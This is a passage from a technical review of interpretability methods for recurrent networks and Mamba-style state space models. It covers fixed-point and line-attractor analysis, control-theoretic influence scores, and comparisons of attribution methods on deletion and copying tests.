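Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that they trained to store three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other inputs. They searched from 600 states the network had visited and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with one unstable direction.

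To check that the network used a saddle to change its memory, they raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The state's path moved closer to the saddle and then crossed to the other memory, just as the single unit does at zero. Two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions, had no obvious use, so finding a fixed point doesn't prove that the network needs it.

A second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Here Sussillo and Barak included the input in their search for fixed points, because each input value creates a different system. For every frequency, they found a fixed point with exactly two unstable directions in the middle of the loop that the state follows. The speed of rotation calculated from the eigenvalues at that point closely matched the frequency of the wave. This is impressive because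 the state never comes near the fixed point while the network produces the wave.

### Adding up evidence along a line

Many tasks require a network to store a graded quantity instead of a few bits. The simplest way to do this is with an integrator, h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t, in which every state is a fixed point and the eigenvalue is exactly 1. In a larger network, such states can form a line attractor. The state then keeps its position along the line and quickly returns to the line after a push in any other direction.

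Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for a line attractor in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained vanilla recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated network on three collections of reviews. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points arranged along a curve. The network in effect counted positive and negative words by moving its state along this curve. Words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it.

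The eigenvalues explain how the count lasts until the end of a review. The slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had memory times of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the slowest direction keeps about 84 percent of the first word's contribution, while the next two keep about 17 percent.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested two predictions of the line attractor hypothesis. First, the state should settle quickly from any starting point once the input stops. When they ran the network without input from randomly chosen states it had previously visited, its motion died away within a few steps. Second, positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions at every point along the line, and they did. The same structure appeared in nearly all combinations of network and dataset, although one vanilla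 network had an unstable oscillation.

The linear approximation also gives a formula for the lasting effect of a word. For a word x read k tokens before the end, the contribution along the slowest direction is

λ^k r (ℓ · J_inp x)

The vector r points along the line. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of the change a word first makes to the state persists along the line and how much fades, so a word can move the state far at first but have almost no lasting effect.

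Neuroscientists call ℓ the selection vector, and it became important in research on how animals switch between tasks. In an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on the context. Recordings from the frontal cortex contained both features, so the brain had not filtered out the irrelevant one earlier. Mante and colleagues proposed that the recurrent dynamics select the relevant feature.

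A system with two state coordinates can do this. The first coordinate holds the evidence, and the second loses half its value at each step. In one context, the lost half is added to the first coordinate, and in the other it disappears. A pulse of 0.5 to the second coordinate has the same immediate effect in both contexts. The evidence then rises to 0.25, then 0.375, and approaches 0.5 in the first context, but stays at zero in the second. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the first context and (1, 0) in the second, and its dot product with the pulse vector (0, 0.5) gives the final effect on the evidence, 0.5 or 0.

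The recordings could fit another explanation, in which the context changes the input itself. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds. Writing s for the selection vector and i for the push from one pulse, they split the difference between contexts into two terms:

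s_rel · i_rel − s_irr · i_irr = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The subscripts denote contexts where the feature is relevant or irrelevant, a bar marks the average over the two contexts, and Δ marks the difference between them. The first term comes from changed inputs and the second from changed dynamics. They split the first term into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it, which gives three mechanisms that a network can combine in any proportion.

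The existing recordings and models were compatible with the full range of combinations, and the rats differed widely although they all performed well. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found the same ambiguity when they fitted linear models to monkey recordings, because a model with changing dynamics and one with changing inputs performed equally well. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* also treats the question as open and uses artificial networks to look for evidence that would distinguish the mechanisms.

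The ambiguity is less serious for artificial networks, because anyone who has the weights can compute s and i directly. But Pagan and colleagues also found that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, reached only a small part of the range of solutions. When several trained networks share a mechanism, as the sentiment networks do, the cause may therefore be the training method rather than the task.

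### How "not" changes the words after it

Word counts alone can't explain why "not bad" is praise. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review. This lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 percent, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores order. The GRU was therefore using word order in some way that the line attractor didn't explain.

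They first studied an invented language in which they knew the right answer. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the value of the next four. In a GRU trained on this language, both words pushed the state off the line attractor, for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". Removing the state's component along one fast-fading direction eliminated the effect of "extremely", and removing its components along two other directions eliminated the effect of "not".

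For real reviews, they measured how a modifier changes the effect of a later word x on the prediction:

change(x) = wᵀ [J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)] x

Here w is the vector that turns the state into a prediction, h* is a state on the line, and h_mod is the state just after the modifier. After "the", the change is close to zero for every word. "Extremely" raises the value of positive words and lowers the value of negative ones, while "not" does the opposite.

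A related measure, applied to the 10,000 most common words, identified obvious modifiers such as "never" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". Two directions off the line accounted for 96.2 percent of the variation in where the modifiers moved the state. Displacements along these directions had average memory times of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, which is how long a modifier's influence lasts.

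Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed these two directions from the state at every step. The GRU no longer handled modifiers properly, and its accuracy fell, whereas removing random directions had a negligible effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the model uses these directions.

An attribution method might give "not" a high score in a particular review, but the score wouldn't show that the word reverses the value of the next few tokens. The dynamical analysis also found an effect that token scores can't capture, because it comes from the GRU's initial state and not from any word. Before the GRU reads anything, its state lies far from the line, in the region where "extremely" sends it, so the first words of a review count for more. Removing the modifier directions from this initial state made the GRU misclassify only 68 more test reviews (0.17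 percent), but removing two random directions made no difference.

The mechanism was simple enough to build into another model. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave a bag-of-words model extra weights that switch on after a modifier, or near the beginning or end of a review, and then fade.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Bag of words with fading modifiers | 95.63% | 90.75% |
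| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

On Yelp, the added weights closed about 90 percent of the gap to the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, the extended model did better than the GRU, which was hardly better than plain bag of words. The added weights can therefore improve a model by more than the GRU's learned mechanism does, so similar accuracy on Yelp doesn't prove that the two mechanisms are the same. The experiments on the GRU's own state are better evidence of its mechanism.

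This work also weakens Mabrok and Zafari's contrast between gradients and dynamics. The input Jacobian is a gradient, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say their method combines attribution with dynamical analysis. Unlike ordinary attribution, it computes the gradient at chosen states, such as the one after "not", and follows how the resulting change fades.

### From the task to the shape of the attractor

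A line is enough for two classes, but other tasks need other shapes. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated network on three types of labels:

| Labels | What the network has to store | Arrangement of the fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| N topics, only one correct | N − 1 relative scores | A simplex: line, triangle, tetrahedron and so on |
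| Star ratings with three or five levels | Sentiment and intensity | A plane |
| N emotions that can occur together | N separate scores | A hypercube, such as a square for two |

A classifier of N topics needs only N − 1 numbers to determine its output probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 6, 4 and 3, so two numbers are enough for three topics. In networks trained on three categories of news articles, the states filled a rough triangle with one topic at each corner. A word such as "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner by about the same amount wherever the state was. With artificial texts, the N − 1 rule held for up to 10 classes.

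In the networks trained on star ratings, intensity had a separate direction from the one running from bad to good, so "okay" counted as evidence for three stars and not merely as a lack of evidence. This was surprising, since one might expect a single line from bad to good. On a single line, several mildly negative words would be equivalent to "horrible".

Aitken and colleagues predicted these dimensions from the training texts alone. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and calculated how many independent directions those counts contained. For star ratings, two directions explained more than 95 percent of the variance, matching the plane inside the network. Attribution can't make such predictions because it needs a trained model and a text to explain.

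The prediction has exceptions. Strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) can reduce the number of dimensions, and weak regularisation can increase it. For the emotion labels, the trained networks matched the expected shape only after Aitken and colleagues balanced the number of examples per class.

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) found larger departures in intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants from a voice assistant. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, they trained small networks on SNIPS, a balanced dataset with seven intents such as playing music or checking the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but networks could solve the task with fewer, and the number depended on network size. The networks had only three to five attractors each, along with a group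 of saddles.

The final states of the sentences nevertheless formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent. Three attractors can't distinguish seven intents, so they don't explain the classification on their own. Voice commands are short, and the state probably reaches its cluster while the input words are still changing it, before it has time to settle at an attractor. For this task, analyzing where the state would go without input misses much of the computation.

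*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, added ATIS, a collection of airline enquiries in which 73.7 percent of the examples have the same intent. The GRU was 93.7 percent accurate overall but failed on some rare intents. To find out why, the researchers measured how well each intent's final states separate from the others, and how closely the output weights for that intent point towards its cluster. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster (0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the output weights pointed elsewhere, and the F1 score was only 0.40. Questions about meals did poorly on both measures and had an F1 of zero.

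An attribution map wouldn't distinguish these two failures. But the diagnosis uses the positions of the final states and no fixed points, so it is better evidence for studying the geometry of states than their dynamics. The evidence for rare intents is also limited, with eight test sentences about flight numbers and six about meals. Questions about quantities did well on both measures but had an F1 of only 0.55, on three test sentences.

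### Problems with the method

Nearly all these studies of text classifiers look for fixed points with the input set to zero, but a network reading text gets a new word at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average word vector in place of zero and got the same results. This is a weak check, because the average was almost zero. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues note that analyzing a system with changing inputs requires more sophisticated mathematics, and treat the zero-input map as a first step.

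The single-unit network shows how the zero-input map can mislead. With no input, the network has two stable states, and a pulse of 1 isn't enough to move it from the lower to the upper one. The map shows the lower state as stable, but a weaker, steady input can erase the memory it holds. Any constant input above about 0.21 removes the lower fixed point, and an input of 0.3 pushes the state past zero if it lasts for nine steps.

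Another objection concerns the mathematical basis of the method. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues justify linearisation with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which states that a nonlinear system behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point, in the qualitative sense. The theorem applies only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue along the line. Consider two systems:

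h_t = h_{t−1} − 0.1 h_{t−1}³

h_t = h_{t−1} + 0.1 h_{t−1}³

Both systems have a fixed point at zero with an eigenvalue of 1, so they have the same linear approximation, under which any small displacement from zero stays constant. But the actual state moves slowly towards zero in the first system and away from it in the second.

Trained networks usually avoid the problem technically, because their slowest eigenvalue is around 0.999 rather than exactly 1. But the theorem then guarantees the approximation only within some possibly tiny neighbourhood of the fixed point. Many of the points in these studies are also slow points, to which the theorem doesn't apply. A separate theory, of normally hyperbolic manifolds, covers an exact line of fixed points if the state contracts in all other directions, and shows that the state settles onto the line and stays there.

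Sussillo and Barak justify their method without either theory, by requiring the linear term of the approximation to be larger than both the leftover drift and the quadratic term. This condition can hold at a slow point, and it is the relevant one when a network runs for only a few hundred steps. The objection therefore undermines an appeal to the theorem more than it undermines the method, provided that researchers check the approximation's accuracy.

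Tests of how well linearised networks match the originals have given mixed results. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised their LSTM around the nearest fixed point to predict each next state, the error was around 10 percent per step. These errors accumulated over many steps and the paths diverged, so the linearised version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 percent worse than the LSTM, which suggests that the task is nearly linear. The linearised LSTM therefore approximates individual steps but cannot replace the full network.

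Most of the evidence for the method also comes from small networks that each perform one task. The intent networks for SNIPS had 10 to 20 hidden units, and the one for ATIS had 64. Sussillo and Barak's first network was larger, but they deliberately chose simple tasks and warned that the method might not work on harder ones. Aitken and colleagues point out that adding up evidence can't by itself solve language modelling or translation. A language model has to predict a different word at every position, so there may be no small set of running totals to find.

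### Using several linear systems

One way to reduce the error is to use many linear systems and switch between them. Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 100 units that reports the average of the last two pulses it received. The task requires two stored numbers, and the network held them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two true fixed points. They replaced the network with the linear systems at 2,000 slow points, always using the one closest to the current state:

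h_t ≈ h*_k + J_k (h_{t−1} − h*_k) + B_k x_t

Here k labels the nearest slow point, and J_k and B_k are the Jacobians there. The original works in continuous time and keeps a small drift term. When a new pulse arrived, this switching model stored the pulse's value with a mean squared error of 0.0067. It was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into the place of the older one, with an error of 0.074.

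Other models switch between linear descriptions because the context changes. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues used one description for each context of the monkeys' task, and linear dynamics driven by external inputs reproduced the recordings accurately within a context. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed a new input Jacobian after each modifier. In the invented language, this Jacobian predicted the effect of the next word to within about 8 percent, even though the state was no longer near a fixed point.

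The analysis can be extended to the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle, which are curved surfaces attached to it. The stable manifold is the set of states that end up at the saddle, and the unstable manifold is the set of paths that leave it. The stable manifold often forms the boundary between the regions that lead to different attractors. An analyst can use this boundary to predict which pushes will change the network's memory, including pushes too large for a linear approximation around an attractor. Sussillo and Barak's experiment with gradually stronger pulses located one point on such a boundary. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found the saddles in their 2024 intent networks but left the regions around the attractors to future work.

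These boundaries move when the input changes. In the single-unit network, the boundary lies at 0 without input and at about −0.21 with a constant input of 0.1. At an input of 0.21, the boundary meets the lower memory and both disappear. A network that reads text would need a new map for every word. In Mamba, each token also changes the decay rates.

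## Influence scores taken from control theory

Control theory describes how a system's inputs, state and outputs affect each other, without first searching for fixed points. A system is controllable if inputs can move its state from any value to any other in a finite time. It is observable if its inputs and outputs are enough to determine its initial state. Mabrok and Zafari base their explanations of Mamba on these two properties, which engineers usually measure with matrices called Gramians.

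For a linear system with constant terms, h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and y_t = C h_t, the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q are

P = Σ_k A^k B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^k

Q = Σ_k (Aᵀ)^k Cᵀ C A^k

with k running from 0 to infinity. In the account given in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025), large entries in P belong to parts of the state that inputs easily influence, and large entries in Q to parts that contribute strongly to the outputs. Engineers don't need to add up the infinite series, because P also solves the Lyapunov equation, A P Aᵀ − P + B Bᵀ = 0, and Q solves a similar one.

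With a single state coordinate, the matrices are just numbers a, b and c:

P = b² / (1 − a²) and Q = c² / (1 − a²)

Suppose every token had the same terms as the first token of the toy model, so a = 0.5, b = 0.693 and c = 1. Then P is 0.640 and Q is 1.333. To raise the state from 0 to 1, the squares of the inputs must add up to at least 1/P, or about 1.56. If the inputs then stop, the squares of the outputs from that moment on add up to Q. Raising a to 0.9 slows the decay and increases P to 2.53 and Q to 5.26, because the state keeps more of each input and affects the outputs for longer.

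P and Q mean little separately, because doubling b and halving c gives exactly the same outputs but makes P four times as large and Q a quarter as large. Their product doesn't change. Its square root, the Hankel singular value, measures how strongly the state connects past inputs to future outputs, and is 0.924 for a = 0.5. In a larger system, engineers can keep the directions of the state with the highest Hankel singular values and discard the rest, a method called balanced truncation.

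### Gramians when the tokens set the terms

These formulas assume constant terms, which a selective SSM doesn't have, so the Lyapunov equation and the classical guarantees for balanced truncation no longer apply. Researchers can still estimate similar quantities by running the model on sample text.

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) uses influence scores to shrink the state of Mamba-2. It scores each coordinate of the state by multiplying the coordinate's squared value by the squared read term and averaging over many tokens. This product is the square of what the coordinate adds to the layer's output, so the score also estimates the damage from removing it. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the lower-scoring half of the coordinates raised perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) from 13.17 to 14.23, while removing a random half raised it to 17.77. Scoring by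 the size of the state alone gave 14.56, and by the read term alone 16.16, so both factors helped.

Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, found that it is better to compress Mamba-2's state by selecting mixtures of coordinates than by selecting individual coordinates. In a typical head, a single direction holds 87 to 93 percent of the state's energy, but it mostly reflects the average of everything the layer writes. The output depends on many more directions, each a mixture of coordinates. They estimated full Gramians from the write and read terms and kept the best mixtures, keeping more in layers that needed more. Halving the state this way raised perplexity by an average of 0.3 points across five model sizes, compared with 1.6 for Menezes and Kyrillidis's method.

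These experiments are good evidence that control-theoretic quantities can predict what happens when part of the state is missing. But the experiments rank parts of the state over a large body of text, while an attribution has to rank the words of a single text.

### A score for each token

Mabrok and Zafari's influence score provides such a ranking. The best argument for it is that control theory applies to an SSM layer's own equations, without the linear approximations that analysts of older recurrent networks need. One forward pass supplies all the terms, so the score requires no trained probe or simpler substitute model. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for a full hidden attention matrix grows with the square of that length.

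For token k, the score adds up the size of its effect on its own output and on every later one:

S_k = Σ_j |∂y_j / ∂x_k|, with j running from k to the last token

The derivative holds the step sizes and the read and write terms constant. An algorithm can compute the sum by working backwards through the text. Let p_k stand for the total effect on all outputs from token k onwards of adding 1 to the state at token k. At the last token p equals C, and before that

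p_k = C_k + Ā_{k+1} p_{k+1}

S_k = p_k B̄_k

In the toy model, p is 1 at token 3, then 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 at token 2 and 1 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.95 at token 1. Multiplying these values by the tokens' write strengths of 0.105, 0.693 and 0.693 gives scores of 0.105 for token 3, 1.317 for token 2 and 1.352 for token 1.

These are the column sums of the hidden attention matrix. With selection held constant, the derivative of output j with respect to input k is the weight α_jk from the unrolled recurrence, so the influence score is the sum of the absolute weights in column k. The same weights are also the layer's Jacobian under the rule that MambaLRP uses for the recurrence. Within a layer, the attention, gradient and control methods therefore all work from a single table:

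| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention, last output | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.105 |
| Gradient × input, selection constant, last output | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.315 |
| Influence score, all outputs | 1.352 | 1.317 | 0.105 |

Mabrok and Zafari's score summarises the hidden attention matrix and is a sum of gradients, which weakens their case against attention and gradient methods. *X-VMamba*, which introduced the score, calls this version the Jacobian method.

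The score measures exactly how much one unit of input at a position can change the outputs in total, regardless of how large the actual input is. If an experimenter sets token 1's input of 2 to zero but keeps its step size, the three outputs fall by 1.386, 0.693 and 0.624. The total is 2.70, which is the input multiplied by the score of 1.352. Like the other two methods, the score leaves out the effects of selection.

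### Why early tokens score higher

The toy model's ranking changes when the score sums over all the outputs. Token 1 then scores slightly higher than token 2 because it influences three outputs rather than two, even though its weight in the last output is only half as large as token 2's.

The effect is much stronger in a longer text, such as one of 100 tokens with identical terms, a decay of 0.9 and a direct effect of 1 on their own output. The first token has an influence score of about 10 but a weight of about 0.00003 in the last output. The last token has a score of 1 and a weight of 1. The influence score ranks all 100 tokens in the reverse order of their weights in the last output.

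The appropriate order depends on how the model uses the outputs. Mabrok and Zafari designed the sum for image classifiers that average the outputs at all positions before classifying, and they repeat that argument in their paper on language models. But a language model predicts the next word only from the top layer's output at the last position. Earlier outputs can still matter in lower layers because they feed the layers above, but the score does not measure which of them the model later uses.

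### Differences between the formula and the algorithm

The algorithm that Mabrok and Zafari give for language models doesn't compute the column sums exactly. It uses the raw write term B where the model uses Δ B, so a token's own step size has no effect on its score. The algorithm also leaves out the decay at the token where the layer reads the output. For example, token 1's effect on output 3 should include decays of 0.5 and 0.9, but the algorithm applies only the 0.5. The paper's general formula also omits this last decay.

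On the toy model, the printed algorithm gives scores of 2.5, 2 and 1. Token 3 has 40 percent of token 1's score instead of 8 percent. The ranking can also be wrong. If token 1 had a step size of 0.01, the layer would write almost none of it. Its correct score would be about 0.02, but the printed algorithm would still give it 2.5, the highest of the three.

The algorithm also differs from the influence score when a channel has several state coordinates, because it takes absolute values before adding the coordinates. Contributions of 0.6 and −0.6 to the same output then count as 1.2 when they should cancel. This is hard to avoid in a fast backward pass, because the exact sum of absolute weights generally requires computing the weight for every pair of tokens. Even with the missing factors restored, the algorithm would compute only an upper bound on the influence score.

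The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed algorithm. The paper also describes the calculation as "feature perturbation and gradient attribution", which doesn't match that algorithm.

### Six experiments on language models

Mabrok and Zafari computed the score for Mamba models with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a second 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on SlimPajama, a filtered dataset. The models continued short prompts by 20 to 40 tokens, and the researchers averaged the scores over the prompt and the new text. They planned ten prompts or variations per category, and a summary chart shows a total of 195 runs.

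| Experiment | What they varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Randomness of word choice, at five settings | Little change |
| Prompt type | Factual, reasoning, creative, technical and ambiguous prompts | Mean scores of 100–127 in the small model, 190–214 in the first large one and 271–300 in the SlimPajama model |
| Word type | Prompts with mostly content words, mostly function words or a mixture | Content words 15–20 percent higher in the SlimPajama model |
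| Depth | Simple, complex and technical prompts | Last third of the layers 6.3 to 11.4 times as high as the first third |
| Position | Important information at the front, at the back or spread out | Prompt tokens higher than generated tokens |
| Noise | Missing articles, typos, synonyms and reordered words | Typos raised the small model's score by 6.2 percent; changes lowered the SlimPajama model's by 2–7 percent |

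Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the score measures a model's capacity and grows with the logarithm of its parameter count. Three models of two sizes can't establish such a law, since any type of increasing curve can be fitted to two sizes. The two large models also differ in their mean scores on reasoning prompts, at 214 and 292.

A more basic problem is that scores from different layers or models have no common scale. In a Mamba-1 layer, multiplying the read term and the direct path by 10 and dividing the output projection by 10 would leave the layer's function unchanged but make its influence scores ten times as high. The comparisons between early and late layers, and between models, may therefore reflect how each layer happens to scale its internal numbers.

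Some of the paper's conclusions also conflict. The results section states that influence rises systematically with prompt complexity, while the discussion calls the scores "remarkably stable" across prompt types. In the SlimPajama model, factual prompts averaged 271 and ambiguous ones 273, which better fits the claim of stability. According to the abstract, only the SlimPajama model ranks content words above function words, but the results section reports this ranking for all three models.

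The conflict over position matters most because it affects which tokens a reader should believe the model relied on. The abstract reports a strong recency bias, but the position experiment found the opposite pattern within texts. The average score of generated tokens was only 0.75 to 0.97 times that of the prompt tokens before them. Mabrok and Zafari take this as a sign that the prompt drives the output. But the score is a sum over later outputs, which favours early tokens, so the result would be unsurprising even if the model treated every token alike.

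Their evidence for recency is that prompts with the important information at the end had a higher average influence score than those with it at the front, 282 against 254 in the SlimPajama model. These averages cover entire texts that differ in wording, so they don't show that the tokens at the end had more influence. The resulting advice to put critical instructions at the end of a prompt may still be right. Wang and colleagues planted a false statement in long documents and asked a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters to retrieve it. The model did better when the statement was near the end, while position made little difference to a transformer of similar size. Unlike the influence score, this retrieval task tests what the model can do with the information.

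The noise experiment needs a similar check. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the small model's higher score as confusion, and the SlimPajama model's lower score as a sign that it dismisses noise efficiently. They didn't report whether the SlimPajama model answered the noisy prompts any better. Typos can also change the number of tokens in a text, and therefore the number of later outputs in each sum.

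None of the six experiments tests whether high-scoring tokens matter more to the output than low-scoring ones. A deletion test would be a straightforward way to check. Kakati and Puhan ran one on images, fixing their method's settings on one set and then replacing pixels in ranked order in 1,000 others. The influence score has no comparable evidence on language models, so there is no reason yet to prefer it to an attribution method that has passed such a test. The survey *When control meets large language models* nevertheless recommends extending the score to more models and using unusual influence patterns to steer them. Mabrok and Zafari similarly propose penalising continuations that cause a sudden rise in influence. Both uses depend on the score tracking something that affects the output.

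### X-VMamba and medical images

In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari first measured each image patch's effect on the final state. The heatmaps were bright mainly in the corners, where the model's scans of the image start and end. They attributed this pattern to the way they measured influence, because decay makes early patches look unimportant and the classifier doesn't use the final state directly. This objection is reasonable for a classifier that averages all the outputs, but it wouldn't apply to a model that predicts from the last position, where the loss of early information is real.

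The Jacobian method replaced this version. Unlike its printed algorithm for language, the one for images adds up a patch's effects on all later outputs before taking the size of the total. Positive and negative effects on different outputs can therefore cancel, as they do when a classifier averages its outputs. The formula the algorithm is meant to implement takes the size of each effect before adding them.

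The paper also offers a faster Gramian method for models with a diagonal A. For each state coordinate i at token t, it computes

C_i² B_i² / (1 − a_i²)

and adds up the coordinates. Here a_i is the decay at token t, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The fraction is the one-coordinate Gramian, which assumes that the same decay continues forever. In the toy model, tokens 1 and 2 both get 0.640 and token 3 gets 0.058. If token 2 had a step size of 10, it would erase almost everything that token 1 had written, but token 1 would keep its score of 0.640. The formula also uses only the current token's read term, so it misses information that the layer stores now and reads later. The method gains its speed by ignoring the changes from token to token that make the model selective.

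Mabrok and Zafari evaluated only the Jacobian method. They trained MedMamba, a medical image classifier, on mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. In sample images, the scores were spread widely in the first layer but concentrated in fewer patches by the third. They were concentrated around the edge of the lesion in the skin images and around abnormal masses in the mammograms. The scores also changed with the direction the model scanned the image.

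The researchers took this as confirmation that the model had learned clinically meaningful patterns, but a plausible map is weak evidence of faithfulness. They didn't measure the overlap with regions marked by doctors or remove high-scoring patches to see whether the diagnosis changed. Their claim that the scores are "faithful by construction" holds at most for the linear recurrence inside one layer with its terms held constant.

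The limitations they list support this narrower reading. The analysis treats each layer separately and doesn't capture the activation functions, normalisation, gates and residual connections between the recurrences, so it can't produce a single map from the original image to the diagnosis. They suggest adapting layer-wise relevance propagation to connect the layers, which MambaLRP had already done in 2024. They also suggest using time-varying Gramians to trace how an input affects the output at one particular later moment. Within a layer, the individual entries of the hidden attention matrix already give that effect for fixed selection terms.

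## How the attribution methods compare when tested

Hidden attention, repaired gradients and LATIM often rank the tokens of the same text differently. Tests of which ranking is right also give conflicting results. MambaLRP scores far better than the other methods when experimenters delete inputs to a classifier, but it scores worse than chance on one measure when a small model copies a string.

### Deletion tests on classifiers

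Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2024, when they introduced MambaLRP. They fine-tuned Mamba models of three sizes on four text tasks: judging film reviews, identifying a medical occupation from a short biography, deciding how two sentences relate logically, and naming the emotion in a tweet. For images, they used the vision model Vim-S on ImageNet.

They scored each method with the same deletion test they used to check MambaLRP's three repairs, blanking out 10 percent of the input at a time. Higher scores are better, and a method that ranks the input in reverse order of importance scores below zero. The text columns below show results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

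| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Sentence pairs | Tweets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
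| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable because they depend on the scale of each model's logits. MambaLRP scores best in every column, and it also scored best on the two smaller language models. Hidden attention combined with gradients usually beats the unrepaired gradient methods, but it only barely beats Integrated Gradients on film reviews and sentence pairs, and it loses to Integrated Gradients on tweets.

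SmoothGrad scored well above zero on all four text tasks with the smallest model and well below zero on all four with the two larger ones. Reversing a ranking reverses the sign of its score, so SmoothGrad's ranking for tweets would have scored 4.228 if reversed, beating hidden attention, which means the method had found the important words but ranked them as the least important. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues added the same amount of noise for every model, which may have been too much for the larger ones.

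In the row for LRP without the Mamba repairs, the only addition to gradient × input is the rule for normalisation layers, which is not specific to Mamba. That rule accounts for about 70 percent of the gain from gradient × input to MambaLRP on film reviews, and slightly more than half on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with the ablation of MambaLRP, in which leaving out only the SSM rule lowered the score to 0.144. The version with none of the three Mamba repairs scored 2.548, so the other two repairs may lower the score when used without the SSM rule.

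The best support for MambaLRP comes from Kakati and Puhan, who developed a competing method, MambaLIFT. In their tests on the smaller VMamba, MambaLRP scored 3.88, compared with 2.54 for the better of two versions of Integrated Gradients and 0.12 for gradient × input. MambaLIFT did slightly better than MambaLRP. They didn't test hidden attention or LATIM.

### Tests with a known source token

A deletion test can't compare a map with a known correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which words a classifier uses. Pitorro and Treviso chose tasks that come closer to providing one. In the first, they trained models with 13 million parameters to read a string of 50 tokens and a separator, then repeat the string. Each copied token has a known source, so a good map should show a diagonal line matching the copied tokens to their sources.

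They measured the match in several ways, including AUC and recall at K. AUC is the probability that a correct link scores higher than an incorrect one, so random scoring would give 0.5. Recall at K is the share of all correct links that are among the K highest-scoring links.

| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 recall | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | – |
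| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

MambaLRP scores worse than chance on AUC, while hidden attention does well. Their recall is almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.22. MambaLRP therefore places about as many correct links near the top of its ranking as hidden attention does, but it ranks many of the others very low. Recall is more relevant for someone who looks only at the brightest cells of a heatmap, and by this measure even LATIM misses most of the correct links on Mamba-1. LATIM does much better on Mamba-2, but there was no Mamba-2 version of MambaLRP to compare it with.

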